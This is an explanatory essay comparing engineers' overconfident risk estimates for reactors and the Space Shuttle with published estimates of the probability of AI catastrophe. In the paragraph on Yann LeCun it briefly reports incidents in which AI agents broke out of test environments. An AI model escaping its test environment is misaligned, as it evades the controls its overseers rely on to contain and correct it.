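# Engineering overconfidence and probability estimates of AI catastrophe

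## The question and the two kinds of numbers it compares

Engineers who calculate the risk of reactor meltdowns, spacecraft losses and similar disasters have often claimed to know small probabilities more precisely than they did, and when they were wrong they usually underestimated the danger. In recent years researchers, executives and forecasters have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence will kill everyone, kill a large share of humanity, or end civilisation. Insiders call this number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Those who worry most expect companies to build systems more capable than any person and fail to give them goals compatible with human survival. The question is whether the people who make these estimates, or the governments that may have to act on them, can learn anything from the engineers' record.

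The two kinds of numbers are awkward to compare because they differ in form. An engineering team that studies a plant usually gives one small number with a range around it. AI catastrophe estimates are single numbers from many people, and few include a range. A complete estimate gives the probability that AI causes a defined disaster by a specific date, but many published figures leave out the definition of the disaster, the date, or both.

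### What an engineer's range means

In a hypothetical power plant, the coolant pipe breaks about once in 500 years, and when it does, the backup cooling fails one time in 20. Multiplying the two gives about one meltdown in 10,000 years of operation. Real studies combine far more steps, but they also get small numbers by multiplying ordinary ones. The inputs come from a reference class, the set of past cases an analyst uses to estimate how often something will happen. In this example, the reference class is similar pipes and pumps.

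Nobody knows those inputs exactly, so the team also gives a range, called an interval. Suppose it is 90% confident that the meltdown rate is between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 2,000 a year. The interval expresses the team's uncertainty about the true rate, not variation in the plant's safety from year to year. If the team gave a hundred such intervals for different quantities, about ninety should contain the true value. The single figure "1 in 10,000" is a point estimate.

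People are overconfident when the ranges they state contain the true value less often than they claim. Calibration applies the same idea to single probabilities. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance, about one in ten happens. Direction of bias, the tendency of errors to fall too high or too low, is separate from both. A team whose ranges miss half the time, equally often on each side, is overconfident but not biased in either direction. If nearly all its misses lie above the top of the range, the team also tends to understate danger, and widening its ranges equally in both directions would be a poor correction.

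A range of this kind also seldom covers model failure, the possibility that the argument or model behind an estimate is wrong. For example, if a single flood can both break the pipe and disable the backup pump, multiplying the two probabilities was a mistake, and better data on pipes would never reveal it.

### A rate per year and a chance by a date

Engineers usually express risk as the number of events expected per year of operation. If the yearly chance f stays constant and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in n years is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the invented plant has about a 0.4% chance of a meltdown over 40 years. A hundred such plants have about a 33% chance of at least one meltdown over the same 40 years. The same plant can therefore look very safe or rather worrying, depending on how many years and how many plants the analyst counts.

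AI estimates usually take the other form, a single probability that the catastrophe happens by a given date. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". CBS News reported the post in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% comes to about 1% a year, but Hubinger does not think the risk is spread evenly. In a follow-up that International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes, he called the risk from current models "low" and said that his worry was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising from systems that improve themselves. The yearly average therefore probably overstates the risk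 he sees next year and understates the risk he sees in the years after such a system appears.

Press coverage sometimes misreports deadlines too. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's post correctly but a few lines later gave his deadline as 2030. The summary bullets of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) give it as "this decade", while the body uses his wording. A 10% chance by the end of 2030 would be about 2.4% a year, more than double what he claimed.

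Experience can also test a predicted rate more directly than the probability of a one-off event. If a hundred plants run for decades, we can compare the number of meltdowns with the number predicted. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, which is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Tetlock's tournaments also produced superforecasters, people picked for their record of accuracy on short-run questions. Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project with which Tetlock is involved, partly addresses this problem. It has AI systems forecast increasingly severe harms from AI, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the loss of 10% of the world's population, and people can at least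 observe the smaller harms. The systems gave a probability of less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050 for around a billion deaths caused by AI, and 8.5% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050.

### Narrow ranges, wide spread

The stated range shows how uncertain one person or team is about their own estimate. The spread between estimators is how far apart different people's estimates are. Either can be wide while the other is narrow.

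Suppose ten people estimate how often a certain type of dam fails. The lowest estimate is one failure per 100,000 dam-years, and each estimate after that is double the previous one, up to 512 failures, or roughly 1 in 200 dam-years. Each person also gives a 90% range, from a quarter below their estimate to a third above it. The lowest person's range is then 0.75 to 1.33 failures, and the next person's is 1.5 to 2.67. The top of each range is less than twice the bottom, while the highest estimate is 512 times the lowest. None of the ranges overlap, so at most one can contain the true rate. Even a reader who knows nothing about dams can therefore tell that at least nine of the people who claimed 90% confidence are wrong.

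All ten might instead estimate 50 failures, each with a range from 5 to 500. Their estimates would be identical, even though each admits great uncertainty. They may agree because they have seen the same good evidence or because they have made the same mistake.

A range is harder to interpret for AI. The dams have a true long-run failure rate for a range to estimate, but human extinction by 2036 either happens or doesn't, and only once. A range around somebody's 10% therefore has to mean something less definite, such as how far that person thinks the number would move after more evidence or a year of argument.

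### What named people have actually estimated

"Doom" covers several outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. It calls a risk existential when humanity goes extinct or can never regain its potential, for example under a permanent tyranny. Extinction is the narrowest of these outcomes, so its probability by a given date can't be higher than that of a broader disaster that includes it.

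Some figures are also conditional. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) say p(doom) typically means the probability of human extinction within this century. They write p(doom | TAI) for the probability of extinction if transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave 50% in October 2026, but only if someone builds superintelligence. A reader who puts the chance of that at 40% would get an unconditional figure of 20%, leaving aside the other ways AI might cause the disaster.

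Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has given roughly the same probability for different outcomes and time frames. In September 2026 a BBC interviewer asked him about a greater than 10% chance that AI kills all humans, potentially within a decade. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", that assuming 1% would be "very foolish", and that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that shortly afterwards he gave 10–20% for "catastrophic harm", a broader outcome, and called it a gut feeling. In October he told the Guardian there was a 10–20% chance of extinction over the coming decades. According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese account of that interview, he added that he was not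 predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious might really happen.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said there is a 0% chance of AI destroying the world by 2030. Hinton and Huang disagree, but a person could consistently believe the chance is 0% by 2030 and 10% by 2036.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, is usually the low entry on such lists, at below 0.01%. That figure dates from April 2024, when he said an asteroid was more likely to wipe people out. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is still not worried "at all" about extinction, which is consistent with the 2024 figure but is not a new estimate. In the article itself, the headline's "zero concerns" refers to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments.

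In September 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly", a phrase that covers much more than extinction and sets no deadline. An older range of 10–25% for a civilisation-scale catastrophe still circulates. Népszava's *„A harmadik verzió, hogy az AI teljesen függetlenül elkezdi irtani az emberiséget”*, an interview in a Hungarian daily, opens by presenting that range beside Hubinger's figure for extinction, as though both were estimates of the same outcome.

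The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives the highest estimate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites him at 99% for an existential catastrophe, with no deadline. Other records of his view run as high as 99.999999%. The first figure implies a 1 in 100 chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the second implies 1 in 100 million.

Some of the ranges listed in tallies were not given as estimates. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has written at length on AI risk, appears as "10–90%". In 2022 he wrote that, if transformative AI came very soon, he would have little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He was describing which of other people's estimates he found reasonable.

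Journalists seek out people with striking views, so these names show the range of opinion but very little about how common each view is. In a large 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a hundred years.

### Tolerance limits

A tolerance limit is the level of risk, usually per year, above which a regulator or a society judges an activity unacceptable. It depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, which an engineering study of the equipment cannot determine.

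To compare an estimate with a limit, a regulator checks that both refer to the same outcome, converts them to the same unit of time, and decides which part of the estimate must meet the limit. The last step can change the result. Suppose the limit for the invented plant is 1 in 5,000 a year. The point estimate, 1 in 10,000, meets it, but the top of the stated range, 1 in 2,000, does not.

Hinton makes this kind of comparison informally when he defends his figures, saying that you would not get into a car if you were told it had a 10% chance of rolling over. Growiec and Prettner make it formally by asking how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. They find that if the risk of extinction cannot be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. This result reverses only if they allow the benefit of greater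 wealth to grow without bound.

### Three candidate lessons

Widening each estimator's range is the correction that most directly addresses the engineers' own mistake. If trained analysts with data on real pumps gave ranges that missed the true value too often, someone estimating the effects of machines nobody has built yet should expect to do no better. An estimator who now says "10% for extinction by 2036" would first have to give a range and then widen it, perhaps from 5–20% to 1–50%. A regulator would return figures without ranges and widen the rest by a factor based on past misses.

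Another is to give weight to disagreement between experts. On this view, the gap between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates is itself evidence of how little anyone knows, however confident each of them is. An estimator would treat other informed people's figures as a reason to revise their own. Hinton did so in 2024, when he said that his own impression was above 50% but that he arrived at 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. A regulator would commission estimates from several people who had not conferred, then either consider the full range or pool the estimates, which means combining them into one by a fixed rule, such as taking the average.

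The remaining option is to stop comparing point estimates with tolerance limits. This would change only how people use an estimate after it is made. Estimators would no longer offer a single figure as proof that a system is safe enough or too dangerous to build, and regulators would no longer approve or forbid a system because that figure fell above or below a limit. Regulators would have to decide on other grounds. They could use the upper end of the estimated range, for example, or require independent testing and the ability to shut a system down, whatever the estimated probability.

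## How engineering risk estimates went wrong

People who cite the engineers' record usually mean two American cases: a 1975 study of reactor meltdowns and NASA's figures for the Space Shuttle. The mistakes were different. The reactor analysts overstated how precisely they knew a small probability, and it is still arguable how far off the probability itself was. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, but two were lost in 135 flights, and both crews were killed.

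### From a tree to a number

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the reactor study in 1972 and hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to direct it. A new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over the study before it was finished. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its document number, took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

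The team had to calculate the risk because there was too little operating experience to measure it directly. American reactors of the relevant type had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a meltdown. Even if such reactors melted down once every 500 reactor-years on average, there would have been about a two-in-three chance of seeing no meltdown in that time.

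The analysts used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backward to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of both.

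In the previous section's invented plant, the backup cooling failed one time in 20. An analyst would get that figure from a fault tree. Suppose the backup has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start one time in 10. Both must fail, so the analyst multiplies and gets 1 in 100. Suppose also that a valve shared by both pumps sticks one time in 50, and that a maintenance worker has left the system switched off one time in 50. Any of these three problems disables the backup, so the analyst adds them: 1/100 + 1/50 + 1/50 = 1/20. (Adding counts the rare double failures twice, which hardly matters when the numbers are small.) In the event tree, the analyst then multiplies the result by how often the pipe breaks.

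A real reactor has billions of possible paths through such a diagram, so analysts discard most of them and calculate the rest. Older safety analyses had simply assumed that the emergency systems would meet some minimum standard. Rasmussen's team instead treated every failure as possible and gave each one a probability, as the first appendix to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* explains.

The study estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia's article on it. For the range, it divided and multiplied its probabilities by 5, which for core melts gives one per 100,000 to one per 4,000 reactor-years.

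### What the Lewis review found

Critics attacked the study at once. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics, past defenders and people who had taken no side. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the method and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error range, a factor of 5, was too narrow. They had no time to work out a better one. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that the findings might be right but that there was no way of measuring whether they were.

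Some of the errors came from failure paths that the team had left out or dismissed. In March 1975, seven months before the NRC published the final study, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves, and their only source of fresh cooling water was a pump meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time. Yet the study did not present fire as an important way for an accident to start. The reviewers also doubted the team's conclusion that earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the risk.

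The seven disagreed about how much accident risk the study could have missed. Some reasoned that several hundred reactor-years of operation should already have revealed signs of any large overlooked danger, so the missing accident paths might raise the estimate by a small multiple at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that anyone could add up the known and unknown accident paths of such a complex machine and be confident that the total risk was as low as the study claimed.

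The best-documented mistake concerned common causes, meaning single events that knock out several parts at once. Control rods stop the chain reaction when operators insert them into the core. A single rod fails about one time in 10,000, and the team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. If the failures were independent, it would be 1 in 10,000 multiplied by itself three times, or 1 in a trillion. If, on the other hand, one rod failure in a hundred came from something that disabled all three, it would be 1 in a million. The team took these as lower and upper bounds and used their geometric mean, the square root of the product:

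√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The team's method gave 1 in a billion, while an ordinary average of the same two bounds gives about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues called the lower bound absurd and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The team had used the same method to estimate the chance that an earthquake would disable two safety systems together.

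The effect on larger results was smaller. The reviewers used later evidence to check the chance that a reactor's whole emergency shutdown system would fail when needed. Staff had found the system inoperable once in 659 reactor-years, during a test at a German reactor of American design. If operators test monthly, a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the system would be out of action about 0.006% of the time. That is four to five times the study's figure, a serious error but much smaller than a factor of 500.

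Scarce data caused further problems. The team studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without widening the uncertainty range to account for differences between plants. Some of those plants lacked an automatic pump cut-off that made one type of accident ten times less likely at one of the two reactors studied. The team had little data on human error, and much of it came from outside the nuclear industry. To show that fault trees worked, the team cited 50 comparisons in which the observed failure rate was within a factor of 4 of the prediction. These comparisons involved simple equipment such as meters and switches, where one component with a known failure rate determines the result.

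Analysts sometimes used a formula in place of missing data. The team estimating how close Browns Ferry had come to a meltdown needed the probability that the last four relief valves would have failed sooner than they did. They assumed that the valves failed at random, with an average life equal to the observed five and a half hours, and calculated a 63% chance of earlier failure. In fact, the valves had stopped because their shared air tank ran out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

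The AEC, which sponsored the study, also had an interest in its result. The team worked mainly at AEC headquarters, and about ten of its members were AEC employees. By the NRC's current account, some AEC officials wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, while others were nervous. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC official Stephen Hanauer asked whether they dared attempt such a study "till we really know how".

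The sponsor's interest is easiest to see in the Executive Summary, the part most people read. The summary put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, against 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles. Its graphs left out later cancer deaths and showed only deaths soon after an accident. Reviewers of the draft had repeatedly asked the staff to relabel these as "early fatalities", but the staff did not. After the Lewis report, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the summary and agreed that peer review had been inadequate. The campaign group WISE International quotes the NRC as also saying that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

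These errors don't prove that the core-melt figure was too low, because others pushed it up. For example, the team gave operators little credit for improvising, although improvisation had saved Browns Ferry. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* compared the Lewis review with earlier reviews by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, and concluded that the study's average was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. Another EPRI report, cited in *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in Nuclear Technology, concluded that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly" so. People who disagreed about whether the study overstated or understated the danger of reactors therefore mostly agreed that its range was too narrow.

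### Core melts since 1975

In 1977, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* disputed the study's assurances. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The American fleet had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. At the study's estimated rate, the chance of a core melt that early was about 2.5%, or about 12% at the top of the study's range.

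But any estimate looks bad if the count stops just after an accident. American reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with only one melt. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, we would expect 0.25 melts, with about a 22% chance of at least one. At 1 in 4,000, we would expect 1.25. The American record fits the study's range, though it fits the top better than the middle. It fits the Science Applications revision less well. If the study's average was 12 times too high, the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, and the chance of at least one melt in 5,000 reactor-years is under 5%.

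Counting water-cooled reactors of the same general type worldwide gives a worse result. Three more cores melted at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, in reactors of American design. That makes four in very roughly 15,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 4,000, which is at the top of the range. This count excludes Chernobyl, whose reactor was of a different type that the study did not cover. The comparison is loose, because one tsunami caused all three Fukushima melts, so they are closer to one independent event than three. Engineers also improved many plants after Three Mile Island, so later reactors differ from those Rasmussen's team analysed.

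How the accidents happened is at least as informative as how many there were. Three Mile Island began as a routine disturbance. A valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified disturbances of this kind, small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect this. The method had identified the right kinds of risk, even though its numerical estimates were unreliable. At Fukushima, the flood destroyed backup power at several reactors at once. The study had handled such common causes of failure badly, and the Lewis review had listed "floods, tsunamis" among the events to guard against.

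### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers had put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management had put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, Feynman noted, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

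Solid-fuel rockets of all kinds had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had used this record to estimate the reliability of the Shuttle's boosters. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fair for mature designs. He thought special care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two boosters, which roughly doubled the risk of a booster failure per flight.

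For the main engines, Feynman made his own rough estimate. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Guessing at one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, and allowing 500 seconds per mission, he got 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding problems that NASA already knew about but had not solved. Others had estimated the total risk from the engines:

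| Who estimated | Chance of failure from the main engines |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The managers did not derive their figure from anything like a fault tree, so it is hard to tell which failure paths they left out. NASA officials rejected the failure record of earlier rockets in a 1985 safety document because the Shuttle carried people, and wrote that "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

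Flight experience couldn't support the low figure either. The shuttle had flown successfully 24 times before the Challenger accident. A vehicle with a 1 in 100 chance of failure per flight would complete 24 flights without failure about 79% of the time, so the clean record was almost no evidence for 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 100. The flights had also produced warnings, because hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Officials called this "a safety factor of three", although the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Feynman compared this to claiming a safety factor for a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through. NASA also had a formula that predicted the erosion, but analysts had fitted it to scattered data, with some points twice as high as the curve and others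 half as high.

Each joint had a second O-ring as a backup, so the design relied on the two seals not failing together. On the morning of the Challenger launch, the cold stiffened both, so a much simpler device than a reactor had the same common-cause problem.

Feynman offered two explanations for management's number. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of its success in order to keep its funding, or the managers may have sincerely believed the figure because they and their engineers hardly communicated. Either way, the low number suited NASA. But Feynman found excellent standards in one part of the Shuttle programme, the testing of flight software. A separate group, working under the same pressures as the rest of the programme, tested the software as though it were a customer looking for the programmers' mistakes, and had found unexpected errors only about six times.

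Feynman examined the boosters, the engines and the avionics (the computers, sensors and controls), and noted that nobody had made a similar study of the orbiter or the external fuel tank. In January 2003, insulating foam came off the tank during launch and struck the wing of the orbiter Columbia, which broke up on re-entry. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and managers had grown used to it, much as they had to eroded O-rings.

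The Shuttle was lost twice in 135 flights, or about once in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. It would have been 39% at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. But the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts re-estimated the risk of past missions at roughly 1 in 10 for the flights up to Challenger, falling to roughly 1 in 90 for the last ones. The record of one loss in the first 25 flights is compatible with a risk of 1 in 10, which would produce one loss or none about 27% of the time. The analysts had the advantage of knowing how both orbiters had been lost.

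### What the estimates had in common

Both estimates were so close to zero that they could be far too low but only slightly too high. If the Shuttle could never have failed, NASA's managers would have overstated the losses over 135 flights by about a thousandth of one Shuttle. NASA lost two Shuttles in those flights, so the managers understated the losses by about two.

An estimated risk of 1 in 100,000 could be too high by as large a factor as it could be too low, since the true risk could be 1 in a million or 1 in a billion. But a risk that much lower would prevent almost no Shuttle losses, while one higher by the same factor would mean losing Shuttles regularly.

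The possibility of model failure makes the imbalance worse. The proper way to combine several models of the same system, set out by Lewis and colleagues, is to multiply each model's answer by the chance that the model is right and add the results. Suppose an analyst gets 1 in 100,000 and is 90% sure of the analysis. If the risk is zero in the remaining 10% of cases, the combined estimate drops slightly, to 0.9 in 100,000. If the risk in those cases is 1 in 100, the combined estimate rises to about 1 in 1,000, about a hundred times the original. By contrast, a 10% estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe can be too low by a factor of ten at most.

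Analysts' mistakes may also make risk estimates too low more often than too high. Omitting a way for the system to fail always makes the total too low, while omitting a way for people to rescue it makes the total too high. The Browns Ferry operators show that the second mistake happens, but it seems easier to overlook one failure path among billions than to forget that operators can intervene.

A single analysis also tended to dominate. Few organisations had the resources to repeat a study that took 70 person-years, and the Lewis group observed that much of the expertise needed to review it belonged to people working in the reactor industry. Recalculating a piece of it could give a different answer. T. Hsieh and David Okrent, for example, found that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk after all. One study can't show how far whole teams diverge when they assess the same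 system. The Shuttle fits this description less well. People inside NASA and at its contractor had many conflicting estimates, but management's official figure did not reflect them.

The assessors also had a stake in the answer. The AEC had promoted the reactors it was assessing, and NASA ran the Shuttle it was vouching for. Rocketdyne's engineers, who estimated the reliability of their own product, gave a failure rate about 30 times lower than Marshall's engineers did. Such a stake affects which errors people look for. When the Lewis group criticised a smoothing procedure that had slightly raised the estimated risk, they remarked that the procedure would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the estimate. But a stake doesn't determine the answer, since Marshall's engineers worked for NASA too, and some of the errors by Rasmussen's team made reactors look more dangerous.

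### The limits of case histories

Two cases are a small sample, and people remember these partly because of an explosion or a meltdown. Successes don't prompt presidential commissions, and studies whose ranges turned out to be about right attract little attention, so we cannot use famous failures to estimate how often engineers' ranges are wrong.

Looking only at failures can make even a correct estimate seem foolish. Suppose engineers correctly estimate that each of a thousand plants has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per year. Over ten years we should expect one disaster. Investigators will then find a document that put the yearly chance at 1 in 10,000, and it will look absurd. Lewis and colleagues made a similar point about the card game bridge, where a player dealt all thirteen spades gets into the newspapers although that hand is exactly as likely as any other specific hand.

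Bad luck could explain Three Mile Island on its own, so that accident doesn't prove Rasmussen's team wrong. But the Shuttle was lost twice in 135 flights, which is far too often for luck to reconcile with NASA managers' estimate. That shows only that one organisation's figure was about a thousand times too low. The error for reactors might be a factor of five or close to nothing, so these cases don't give a general correction. To measure how much too narrow engineers' ranges usually are, researchers would need to collect estimates made before the outcomes were known, including the unremarkable ones that proved accurate.

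## What happened when several engineering analysts assessed the same thing

The Reactor Safety Study gave the public one range for the risk of a core melt because the government had paid one team to calculate it. Many people have published their own estimates of AI risk, ranging from below 0.01% to 99%. This difference alone doesn't show that the engineers were overconfident, or that people who estimate AI risk are, as a group, more open about how little anyone knows. Several engineering teams might have disagreed just as widely about the risk of a core melt. On a few occasions, several engineering teams have assessed the same thing.

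### The European exercises at Ispra

In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised a series of benchmark exercises from its site at Ispra, Italy, to measure the uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment. This term covers methods built on event trees and fault trees. Poucet (1991), in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, lists four exercises, on the reliability of safety systems, common causes of failure, human error and complete accident sequences.

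In the exercise on common cause failures, ten teams worked on the same set of problems about the Grohnde reactor in West Germany, according to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987). They studied its auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies cooling water when the main supply stops. The organisers hoped the series of exercises would eventually lead to procedures everyone could agree on.

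Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the exercise on human error, according to Poucet's *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (1988). The organisers needed three rounds to get comparable answers. In the first, each team decided for itself which operator errors to count, so the teams estimated the probabilities of different errors. In the second, the organisers defined the errors, but the teams' estimates still differed considerably. "The operator fails to start the pump" can cover a single action or a long sequence of noticing, deciding and acting, and a team that pictures the sequence will find more ways for the operator to fail.

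The best evidence about the teams' own ranges comes from an early exercise on system reliability. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that each team's error range was "significantly narrower" than the spread of the teams' point estimates. If each team centred its range on its own estimate, the ranges of the lowest and highest teams did not overlap. Nobody knew the system's true reliability, but at least one of those two ranges must have missed it, as in the example of the ten people and the dams.

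### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Of these exercises, the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, has the fullest published numbers. The Joint Research Centre and Risø, a Danish national laboratory, asked seven teams to analyse the same ammonia store. The teams came from a consultancy, a university, several research institutes and Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a safety regulator. Ammonia is a toxic gas at ordinary temperatures. The plant kept up to 15,000 tonnes of it as a liquid at −33°C in one large tank and up to 1,000 tonnes under pressure in ten smaller ones. Deliveries came by ship, truck and pipeline. All seven teams got the same documents, could visit the site and saw the answers to one another's questions.

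Six of the teams calculated how often each of eleven accidents would happen. For a break in the arm that connects a delivery truck to the plant, their estimates ranged from about once in 270 years to about once in 7 million years. For a break in one ten-inch pipe, the highest estimate was 20,000 times the lowest.

Much of the difference between the estimates came from ordinary choices about inputs. One team assumed that 100 metres of the ten-inch pipe mattered and that the plant used it for 20 hours a year. At one break per 10 million metre-years, that gives about one break in 50 million years. Another team used almost the same rate per metre but assumed 800 metres of pipe in constant use, and got one break in about 14,000 years, which is 3,500 times as frequent.

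Some teams also interpreted the same source differently. Two teams used the same source of failure data to estimate the chance that the large refrigerated tank would rupture, and one got 1 in 2 million a year while the other got 1 in 100 million.

The coordinators then removed the differences that came from poor knowledge of the site. They told every team to assume 10 metres of each pipe, the same hours of use and the same number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. This table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for seven of the eleven accidents, worked out from the frequencies that Lauridsen and colleagues list:

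| Accident | First round | After common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Four-inch distribution pipe breaks | 7,000 | 44 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 100 | 50 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's own tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

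The pipe estimates came close together. The tank estimates hardly moved, except that the gap grew for the truck's tank because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining differences as mostly a factor of 10 to 100, with the truck's unloading arm as the exception. That slightly understates the disagreement, given the figures for the ship's arm and the truck's tank.

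The teams still disagreed about the unloading arm because one of them had analyzed it in more detail. That team split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck drives off while still connected, a flange (the collar that joins two pipes) is defective, or a worker connects the flanges badly. Databases had a failure rate only for the first cause, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic, and without it the highest estimate would be only 40 times the lowest. But a truck can drive off while connected, and a team that used a general figure for broken arms may have left that out, so the outlier could be either the least or the most accurate of the six estimates.

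The exercise can't show whether the teams were overconfident, because nobody had a measured rate to check against and the teams gave single numbers without ranges. But their disagreement does set a minimum on the error. If the highest estimate is 14,000 times the lowest, at least one of those two teams is wrong by a factor of about 120 (the square root of 14,000) or more, whatever the true rate is.

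The teams agreed more about which accidents were more likely than about how often they would happen. The six teams that calculated frequencies mostly ranked the same accidents as most and least likely, perhaps partly because they shared an approach. The seventh team used a different method and got a different order. It counted how many independent things had to go wrong before each accident could happen, without considering how likely each was. Four of the six teams put the break at the ship's unloading arm at the top of their lists, but the seventh counted four barriers against it and placed it among the least likely accidents.

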